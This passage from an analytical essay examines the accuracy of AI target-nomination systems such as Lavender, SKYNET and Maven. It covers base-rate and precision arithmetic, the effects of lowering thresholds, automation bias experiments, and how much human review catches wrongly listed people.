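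The finding most relevant to nomination is that contradictory intelligence harmed Claude's decisions more than missing intelligence did. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information in a scenario, Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they instead replaced 40% with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict. Adem's file would contain such a conflict if one informant called him the group's technician and another called him a repairman.

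*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested something easier, knowledge of the rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and most models answered more than 90% correctly. In one question, an attack is expected to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model would apply the law correctly to a real file.

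Simulations can compare models under identical conditions and show that a kind of failure can happen. They cannot measure the error rate of a system in the field, where the model may have had extra training, works with classified data and has its output checked by human reviewers. These differences could raise or lower the error rate. The models in the three benchmarks choose kinds of target or plan operations. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model helps determine whether a particular person belongs to an armed group, which is what nomination requires.

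### Using a model to find evidence against a nomination

The abilities that let a model build a case against Adem could also help to clear him. An analyst with 50 files to review cannot listen to 400 people's calls for each man, but a model could search all of them for signs of an innocent explanation. It might find the conversations about cracked screens, an advertisement for the shop, and a note from an earlier analyst who had rejected the nomination. It could also list what is missing, such as recent confirmation that Adem still uses the phone. A classifier that works only from call records cannot do any of these things.

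A 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed 175 people, shows how useful such a search could be. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One does not blame Claude for the error. A model told to compare each target's record with recent imagery might have flagged the fence, though one that only summarised the old record would have repeated the mistake.

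In tests by Li and colleagues, five models complied with the law more often, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, when they reasoned step by step before deciding. The researchers suggest telling models to list three legal constraints before they recommend anything. The idea is sensible, but the measured gain came from the models' built-in reasoning modes, so it is only indirect evidence that this instruction would help.

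Models' tendency to ignore conflicting reports is a reason to doubt that they can reliably find evidence in a person's favour. A military could test this by inserting one exculpatory record into each of several hundred old files and counting how often the model reports it, both when asked for a summary and when asked for evidence against the nomination. The test should also include other files with no such record, to check whether the model invents innocent explanations, which could clear a real fighter. Maven Logic already lets users build and test functions of this kind, though nobody has publicly reported that a unit has done so.

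## Error rates, base rates and where the threshold is set

A program that ranks people by their phone habits or by a language model's reading of their calls will miss some members of the targeted group and flag some outsiders. Developers can measure both kinds of error in tests, but the share of people on a list who belong there also depends on how rare members are among the people screened.

### From error rates to precision

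Let π be the base rate, *s* the detection rate (another name for recall) and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of outsiders whom the program nominates. A population of *N* people contains π*N* members, of whom the program nominates π*sN*. It also contains (1 − π)*N* outsiders, of whom the program nominates (1 − π)*fN*. Precision is the number of correct nominations divided by the number of all nominations, and *N* cancels out:

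precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a new program detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 10% of other people (both rates are invented). In Adem's town, where 20 of the 1,000 residents are fighters, it nominates 18 fighters and 98 other people. Only 18 of the 116 nominations are correct, a precision of about 16%.

The program's seller could truthfully call it 90% accurate, since it correctly classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the category is rare. A program that nominated nobody would classify 98% of the town correctly but find no fighters.

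With the same two error rates, precision changes greatly with the population:

| Base rate | Precision if *s* = 90% and *f* = 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

The program would therefore have a precision of 90% when developers tested it on equal numbers of fighters and outsiders, but 16% when operators ran it on the whole town. The table also shows why it helps to narrow the search first. If other intelligence had already reduced the group to 40 men, half of them fighters, the same program would produce a much more accurate list.

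Detecting all 20 fighters would raise the program's precision only to 17%. To reach 90% precision while still detecting 18 fighters, the program could wrongly flag only 2 of the 980 outsiders, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. When a category is rare, precision depends almost entirely on how well the program rejects people who resemble members, such as repairmen, relatives and medics.

### SKYNET's false alarms

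The NSA's SKYNET slides give false-alarm rates for several versions of its courier detector. Each rate applies at the threshold where the detector misses half of the known couriers. Multiplying the rates by the 55 million phone identifiers gives the number of false alarms to expect across Pakistan:

| Detector | False-alarm rate in the slides | Expected false alarms among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
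| Closeness to the average courier, using all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly derives the 99,000 false alarms from the 0.18% rate. SiliconANGLE (2016) attributed that figure to the 0.008% rate, which overstates the better detector's false alarms more than twentyfold.

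Even 4,400 false alarms would outnumber the correct detections unless more than 8,800 of the phones belonged to couriers, because the detector finds only half of them. The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 1,000, an invented figure that is probably too high for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The detector would find 500 of them. Couriers' phones would then make up about 0.5% of those flagged by the random forest trained on known couriers, and about 10% of those flagged by the one with extra examples.

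Both error rates are uncertain. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 random phones, so 0.008% represents just 8 phones. Because that count is so small, chance variation means the expected number of false alarms across Pakistan could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because there were only seven known couriers' phones to find. A measured detection rate of one half is compatible with a true rate of roughly 20% to 80%. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes Patrick Ball, the statistician who criticised the training data, calling the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

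Another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, became slightly worse when the analysts added the extra examples, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. To calculate it, they divided 1 by the rank of each courier's phone in the detector's list and averaged the results. If they used the same seven phones, a detector that recognised only one courier well, ranking that courier's phone second and the other six near the bottom, would also score 1/14.

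A threshold set to catch half of the couriers would let 99,000 phones through, but the slides examine only the 500 highest-scoring phones, so this figure does not mean that the NSA treated 99,000 people as terrorists. The agency was already watching 21 of those 500 and 6 of the top 100, whereas random selection would have produced 0.64 and 0.13 on average. Popular Science cautions that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined the method or dropped it.

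### What Lavender's 90 per cent measured

The 90% accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender is its precision, the estimated share of names on its list that were correct. According to Abraham, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom the program had already selected.

The 16% calculation therefore does not apply to Lavender. The length of the list also rules out a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a population of 2.3 million, that rate would have put about 226,000 outsiders on the list, about six times the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked in total.

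If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly flagged 10% of 37,000 people, or about 3,700 of roughly 2.26 million non-members, a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. The 33,300 people it flagged correctly would be 90% of the members if the two armed groups had about 37,000 between them, as Israeli estimates imply. SKYNET's random forest had a similar false-alarm rate when trained on known couriers, but it missed half of them.

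Lavender may have reached a precision of 90%, since Israel had far more data on Gaza's residents than their call records. But the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, and far more people are affiliated with Hamas than fight for it. A higher base rate makes 90% precision easier to reach, so the program could have scored 90% without being good at recognising fighters.

Taken at face value, the figure implies about 3,700 wrong names. Andersin reaches a similar conclusion, in Altiorem's summary of her article: the program may have misclassified several thousand people. The true number could differ even if the checkers made no mistakes, because a random sample may happen to contain too many or too few errors. For a measured share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% range is

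*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Abraham does not give the exact sample size. If it was 300, the range for the error rate is 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. A sample of 1,000 would have narrowed the range to about 3,000 to 4,400 people.

That range accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes by the checkers, who could not know for certain who belonged to Hamas and had to compare Lavender's choices with other intelligence. If much of that intelligence came from the same phones as Lavender's data, they would have approved some of the program's errors. If they recognised every real affiliate but also wrongly approved a third of the non-affiliates, a measured precision of 90% would mean a true precision of 85%.

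The range is also based on the assumption that affiliated people are lawful targets, but affiliation alone does not make them so. If the checkers correctly recorded 90% of the people on the list as affiliated, but a fifth of those people had only civilian roles, 72% of the list would be lawful targets (90% × 80%).

| Assumption | Wrong names among 37,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reported 90% is exact | 3,700 | Officers' testimony |
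| The checkers examined 300 people | 2,400 to 5,000 | Testimony, with an assumed sample size |
| The checkers passed a third of outsiders | 5,550 | Illustrative |
| A fifth of the affiliates had only civilian roles | 10,360 | Illustrative |

The last two rows show that modest faults in the check could matter more than the sampling error, and that checking more people in the same way would not reveal those faults. These rows are not estimates of what happened in Gaza.

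The 90% figure also may not describe the list at its peak of 37,000. Staff reportedly made the check about two weeks into the war, and the threshold changed repeatedly, so the army may have drawn the sample when the threshold was higher and the list shorter.

The IDF says its tools reduce the risk of errors, but it gives no error rate with or without them. If analysts investigated every name independently, as IDF procedures require, they could have removed some of the 3,700 before anyone approved a strike, but this would not change how many errors the program passed on to them.

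One of Abraham's sources said that even if an officer did not know whether the machine was right about a man, "you know that statistically it's fine." An average accuracy of 90% might help a commander predict how many mistakes a campaign will involve. It gives an officer much less information about any one man on the list, because the list includes both people with very high scores and people who barely passed the threshold.

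### Lowering the threshold

On the first list for Adem's town, lowering the threshold increased the number of nominations from 12 to 50 and reduced average precision from 75% to 30%. Only 6 of the 38 people added were fighters, or 16%, which is lower than either average.

The same arithmetic applies to a long list with high average accuracy. Suppose Lavender correctly identified 95% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people on its list and 90% of all 37,000. The 95% figure and the cutoff at 20,000 are invented.

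| Group | People | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Added by lowering the threshold | 17,000 | 14,300 | 2,700 | 84% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |

Lowering the threshold makes the list 85% longer and multiplies the errors by 3.7. About one in six of the people added should not be on the list. That figure is more useful for the decision than the drop in the list's accuracy from 95% to 90%, which a commander might accept as a small loss.

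The 84% figure overstates the chance that the last people added to the list are members. If the list's precision falls steadily as it grows from 20,000 to 37,000, the person with the lowest score on it has only about a 79% chance of being a member. In general, when a list of *n* people has precision *P*, the chance that the next person added is a member is *P* + *n* × (d*P*/d*n*), where d*P*/d*n* is the change in precision for each person added. That change is negative when the score works, because the program adds the likeliest members first. It is multiplied by *n*, so on a large list the next person's chance is substantially lower than *P*.

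Using a list's average instead of each person's own chance of being correctly identified can affect whether an attack is defensible. In the earlier example of Schmitt and Schauss's formula, an attack on a low-ranking fighter required a chance of correct identification above 80%. An officer who used the list's 90% average would approve everyone on it, including people near the bottom whose own chances were too low to meet that threshold. Haque's minimum standard of reasonable belief also requires evidence about the person rather than the average of a list.

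A wrong nomination does more harm when the strike also kills bystanders. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. If such a nomination was wrong, those deaths would have brought no military gain. The IDF denies working this way and says its procedures require it to assess each strike individually, "not categorically".

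B., the senior officer who gave the peak figure of 37,000, told Abraham that the army lowered Lavender's threshold to get more targets. On days without enough highly rated targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He described constant pressure from above ("They really shouted at us") and said his unit finished its targets very quickly.

B.'s account of a shifting standard for who counts as a "Hamas operative" may combine two different changes. One is accepting lower scores, which adds people who resemble known fighters less closely. The other is broadening the definition of an operative, which changes whom the developers or checkers count as a correct identification and so can add rescue workers with very high scores. Raising the score threshold again would undo only the first change.

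The account rests mainly on one officer, and the IDF does not discuss thresholds in its public statement. Another source described adding 1,200 names to a tracking system when attacks slowed, which is consistent with what B. said. B.'s account also fits how a ranked list works when commanders want a steady supply of targets. As the force attacks the people at the top or loses track of them, each day's quota has to come from further down. The demand for a certain number of targets therefore lowers the standard of evidence even if nobody decides to lower it.

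Pressure for more targets reportedly came from the top of the government. Ben Daniel recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that, about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said he did not care about targets and told the chief of staff to bring down buildings. The exchange came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists and did not concern suspicion scores. It makes B.'s account of the pressure more plausible, but it does not establish who ordered the lower threshold or whether anyone estimated the consequences.

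In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), a joint interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says that once everyone has a score, the military only has to set a threshold to produce targets. One of Abraham's sources said that "the targets never end." Analysts who build each case by hand run out of targets when they run out of evidence, but once a program has scored the whole population, there is always another person to select.

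### Errors at successive stages

Mistakes about who has a phone and where he is add to mistakes in the score. If the force is right 90% of the time (an illustrative rate) about each of identity, phone and location, and the errors are independent, it will be right about all three 73% of the time. To be right about all three 90% of the time, it would have to be right about each one about 96.5% of the time.

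The errors may not be independent. A man who is hiding from surveillance might both lend out his phone and sleep away from home, so the same case would fail at two stages. However the errors are related, the overall chance of being right must be between 70%, if they never overlap, and 90%, if they all fall on the same cases.

Testimony supports the claim that errors occurred at each stage, but does not establish their size. Abraham's sources described wrong identities and borrowed phones. They also said that strikes sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked his location in real time. B. said that in the first days of the war, forces "took down four buildings when they knew the target was in one of them." He did not say whether Lavender had supplied that target, but the episode shows how much uncertainty about location the army was prepared to accept.

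A single error rate for all the stages hides who dies when each one fails. If the identity is wrong, the strike kills a civilian whom the army mistook for a fighter, along with anyone beside him. If the phone has changed hands, the victim may be the fighter's son. If the fighter has gone out, the strike misses him and may kill his family. Better scoring would reduce only the first of these errors.

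Some errors occur before a system scores anyone. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. She cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, she says, a model confused something like "payment" with "payload", which led to people being added to a target list, though someone caught the mistake.

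If nobody had caught the mistranslation, later software could have treated it as fact. A classifier might have raised the men's suspicion scores, and a language model might have cited the supposed payload in a written case against them. An officer would then have seen two apparently separate reasons for suspicion, both based on one mistranslated word. Multiplying error rates doesn't capture this problem, because the later programs can work as designed and still make the original error more convincing.

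The same example also shows how a chain can become more reliable than its weakest part. A stage can remove earlier errors if it goes back to the original recording, but if it only passes on its input, it adds its own. Whether human review can correct earlier errors therefore depends on whether the reviewer checks the recording or only the previous stage's output.

### Comparing software with human analysts

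People also make mistakes, so a program's errors should be judged against those of the analysts it assists or replaces. B. relied on this comparison when he defended Lavender, but published tests mostly compare people and software on other tasks.

The best-known figures for Maven concern object recognition. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60%, or 30% in snow. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* dates the 60% figure to US military testing as of 2024. Software has changed a lot since then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how sharply accuracy can fall in conditions that differ from the training data.

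Khlaaf says that AI targeting systems have a baseline accuracy and reliability of 30 to 60%, which she considers not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She does not give a source for the range in the interview, though it matches the old Maven results. If it comes from them, it cannot support so broad a conclusion, because the share of tanks that a program recognises in images cannot be used to calculate the share of people on a target list who are civilians.

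A more recent experiment favoured the software. In DASH-3, a US Air Force exercise, people and AI systems planned responses to battlefield problems. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the human planners took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) reports a figure of 97% for the best AI system and says one system worked up to 90% faster than the people. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the comparison had plenty of caveats. The outlet also noted that planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

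The large gap is good evidence that software can beat people at producing workable plans under time pressure, but weak evidence about how well it nominates people. An expert can tell from a plan whether the aircraft have enough fuel, but nobody can tell from Adem's file with the same confidence whether he works for the group, because the deciding fact may not be in it.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that analysts told real images from AI-generated ones with 72% accuracy before a short training course and improved by 9 percentage points after it. Their recognition of real images rose by 14.2 points, so they mistook fewer real images for fakes. The analysts were judging images, not people's status. Still, their accuracy before training is an imperfect standard for a machine to meet, and a short course can raise that standard.

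The American strike on the girls' school in Minab is the case most often discussed as a possible AI error. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the strike appears to have resulted from faulty historical data, which would make it a human error caused by a lack of diligence. That fits the preliminary findings reported in the press. But *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department had issued no official statement by mid-July 2026, and Khlaaf considers it unclear whether AI contributed. Even if RUSI is right, one strike cannot show how often analysts make such mistakes.

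A fair test of nomination would give analysts and software the same past case files, including some on people whose status investigators later established from independent evidence. Both would apply the same legal definition, and the researchers would report how many members each found and how many outsiders each flagged. They should also test analysts working with the software, since that is how armies say they use it. No results from such a test are public for Lavender, Maven or any other system that might nominate people.

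Software with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more mistakes, because it can nominate many more people. Suppose that analysts working by hand develop 50 targets and are right about 80% of them (these figures are invented), while a program nominates 37,000 people and is right about 90%. The analysts make 10 mistakes and the program makes 3,700, which is 370 times as many, even though its error rate is half theirs. Ben Daniel makes this argument when he writes that "accuracy is not the same as restraint."

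A program's mistakes are also more consistent than those of human analysts. Analysts working separately might disagree about Adem, and one of them might happen to know his shop. A program that misclassifies repairmen as fighters will tend to do so in every town where it runs. This makes the fault easier to correct once someone finds it, but it also means that nobody is spared by having a more careful analyst review his file.

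Whether the extra errors count against the software depends on what the army would have done without it. If commanders would have bombed just as much with worse information, a list that was 90% right could have saved lives. One of Abraham's sources gives this argument some support. He called low-ranking militants "garbage targets" but considered bombing them more ethical than destroying evacuated high-rises merely for deterrence. His comparison implies that the army was doing both. If so, the strikes on people Lavender listed added to the destruction of buildings rather than replacing it, and greater accuracy elsewhere did not offset the danger to people wrongly listed.

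## What human review catches and misses

Armed forces that use nomination software usually respond to concerns about wrong names by saying that people check the names. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy implies about 3,700 wrong names before any check. The number that reviewers would remove depends mostly on what evidence they look at and how readily they reject the software's nominations.

### The written rule and the reported check

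The IDF's procedure requires three people to act on a suggested target before a strike. A trained intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. Officers who identify targets are not allowed to also decide to strike them.

The published summary requires an analyst to independently examine the Gospel's suggestions, but its rule for Lavender is less strict and prohibits only using the system as the sole basis for identifying a target. Even the Gospel rule allows a cursory check, since the analyst works from the sources behind the suggestion and adds others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who just rereads the records the software has already processed could be following the rule. The summary also sets no minimum time for the examination.

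Abraham's sources described a much less thorough review for the junior operatives whom Lavender marked. They said that once the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists, nobody had to find out why the program had chosen a man or look at the raw intelligence about him. B., the senior officer, had to establish that the target was male. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, and he thought he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

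Lack of time alone probably doesn't explain why B.'s checks were so short. Checking sixty targets for 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each would have filled a ten-hour shift, which is long but possible in a war. If B.'s account is right, it is more likely that the army had decided longer checks were unnecessary.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of how people respond to AI advice, states in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, the footnote attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But a commander can accept both a low confidence level and a short check, and the footnote doesn't explain what B. was doing if his account is wrong. His testimony is still good evidence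 about his own work, though weaker evidence about the whole army's.

American approvals also appear to be fast, though the targets are different. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a US Army targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. This doesn't show that the quicker approvals were worse, because the software may have gathered information the officer previously had to look up. Still, an officer who used Maven but kept to 30 targets an hour could have spent the extra 75 seconds on each one looking for mistakes.

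### Why checking for a man finds so little

According to Abraham's sources, the sex check rested on the assumption that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so if Lavender had marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. That inference is reasonable, but hearing a male voice on the phone doesn't confirm that Lavender was right, because most of the people it wrongly flags would also have male voices.

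| Reason for the wrong nomination | Does the sex check find it? |
|---|---|
| A police officer or rescue worker communicates like a fighter | Only if the worker is a woman |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a fighter | No |
| A fighter gave his phone to his wife | Yes, if she is the one who speaks |
| A fighter gave his phone to his brother | No |
| Adem repairs fighters' phones | No |

Learning that a person picked at random from a town is male would roughly double the chance that he is a fighter, because it rules out about half the town. On a list of nominations, the same fact adds almost no information, because the program has already selected people whose phones and movements resemble those of male fighters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that 95 of those 100 people are men (an invented share). Checking everyone's sex without error would remove 5 names, leaving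 995 people, of whom 9.5% are wrongly listed, compared with 10% before.

Doing the check more carefully wouldn't help. An officer could listen for an hour and become completely certain that Adem is a man.

### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves Adem because the program nominated him. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst might overlook a real fighter whom the program ranked low, or assume that a building is not a school because no warning appeared.

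People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise. A review process that only encouraged officers to distrust software could therefore also cause deaths.

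Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) measured both tendencies in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia). Participants identified aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

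Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, with a note that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew more were less prone to it. A short familiarisation course could therefore make an officer more trusting of AI, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

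In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of wrong advice covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by looking carefully at the picture.

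| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row is the better measure of human review. The second row includes many rounds in which the AI was right, so its percentages understate how often bad advice misled people. In the third row, cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

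Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Timing could also explain it, since the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar. Skill could also be a factor. The cadets were much better at the task, while the public's practice score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. However, adjusting statistically for practice scores did not remove the gap, which slightly supports the training explanation.

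The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. Cadets "rejected" correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public did so in 45.1%, but these rates may include rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right and had nothing to change. The analysis covered 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9) that would be expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they can't separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

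Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, whether it was a human or an AI. That is sensible if the adviser really was well tested. But it also means that telling officers a system is 90% accurate will make them more willing to follow it in every case, including those at the bottom of the list, where it is less accurate.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which civilian volunteers briefly saw aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their final answers were substantially less accurate than their first ones.

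The cadets' 8.3% comes from rounds in which the answer was visible in the picture. Holbrook's volunteers could check the robot's answers only against a fading memory and couldn't have known that those answers were random, so deferring to the robot wasn't foolish. An officer reading Adem's file resembles the volunteers more than the cadets, because a list of calls has no visible feature, such as a wing tip, that would settle the question. He may also reasonably assume that the program has drawn on more information than he has seen.

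Neither experiment tested working target analysts. Kahn and colleagues call their findings the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers. They cite earlier surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such surveys record what people think they would do, and an officer who supports strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve files without checking them carefully when tired.

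The experiments also don't reproduce long runs of correct nominations. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer of a list that is 90% right would see nine correct nominations for each wrong one, and would rarely learn afterwards which ones were wrong.

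Automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis for Lavender, though. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the orders. B. described a policy that made it his job to confirm a target's sex, rather than an experience of being fooled by a machine. Training in critical thinking would not have changed what that policy told him to check.

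### How many errors a review removes

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the wrong nominations and mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones (both rates are invented). The reviewer therefore removes 30 wrong names and 18 correct ones. That leaves 952 people, of whom 70, or 7.4%, are wrongly listed.

In general, let *c* be the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer catches and *r* the share of sound ones that he rejects. The odds that an approved nomination is wrong are then

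odds after review = odds before review × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *r*).

The odds that a nomination is wrong are 100 to 900 before review, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.70/0.98 gives odds of 0.079, which correspond to the same 7.4% error rate. If *c* and *r* are equal, the fraction is 1, and review can shorten the list but doesn't change the error rate. To reduce the error rate from 10% to 1%, a reviewer who rejects 2% of sound nominations would have to catch 91% of the errors.

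| Review of 1,000 nominations | Wrong names removed | Sound names removed | Approved | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex check | 5 | 0 | 995 | 9.5% |
| Rejecting 48 names at random | about 5 | about 43 | 952 | 10% |
| The reviewer in the example | 30 | 18 | 952 | 7.4% |
| A stricter reviewer | 80 | 90 | 830 | 2.4% |

The second and third reviewers have identical approval rates, so an army that published how many nominations its officers reject would show that they sometimes refuse, but not whether they refuse the right ones. The stricter reviewer in the last row takes 90 real fighters off the list, and some of them may go on to kill. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who stay on the list. For a strike on a man at home with his family, the law's presumption of civilian status favours the stricter reviewer.

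The stricter reviewer will usually need more time, and here the arithmetic explains why short checks are so tempting.

| Time per nomination | 1,000 nominations | 37,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours |
| 45 seconds (80 an hour) | 12.5 hours | 463 hours |
| 2 minutes (30 an hour) | 33 hours | 1,233 hours |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 74,000 hours |

One officer can check 1,000 names in less than a working day at 20 seconds each, but would need a year at two hours each. A team of 300 analysts working ten hours a day could spend two hours on each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list and finish in about 25 days. Israel's targets division reportedly had hundreds of staff, though they also had other work. Reviewing the whole list with some care would have been slow and taken a lot of staff time, but it was possible, and the army would have attacked fewer people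 in the first weeks.

The same arithmetic limits how far a force can cut staff. The pace on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran was roughly 1,000 targets a day. At that pace, a team of 20, the size of the one in Maven's exercises, could give each target at most 29 minutes of one person's time, even if nobody slept. That time would have to cover everything, including choosing the weapon. US forces had more than 20 people working on targets in the war, and analysts had presumably examined many of the targets before it began. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. Some of the time saved had surely been wasted on tasks such as copying data between systems, but some may have given colleagues a chance to notice that a file was out of date.

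### When a second look adds information

A check helps only if a wrongly listed person is more likely to fail it than a rightly listed one, and this usually requires evidence that the program did not already use. Time alone doesn't make a review useful, as the sex check shows.

Adem's 15 contacts with fighters put him on the list. An officer who opens the file and counts 15 contacts has confirmed only the count. If he sends someone to look at the shop, or listens to a few of the calls, he may find evidence of whether Adem is a repairman or a technician. Suppose this separate evidence supports the nomination for 90% of real fighters but only 20% of people wrongly listed. At these rates, which are the stricter reviewer's in the table, review cuts the share of wrong names from 10% to 2.4%.

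The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, now before the US House, would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill in July 2026. This is a better rule than one that only requires a human decision, but a non-AI source can still repeat the original mistake. An informant may have heard about Adem from the same customers, and an old file typed by a human analyst may be wrong.

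In the Minab school strike, the target was a building rather than a person. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the site as a school. But reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

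The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes an analyst who had recorded changes at the site years earlier. The note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. The review failed because nobody compared the analyst's note with the record under review.

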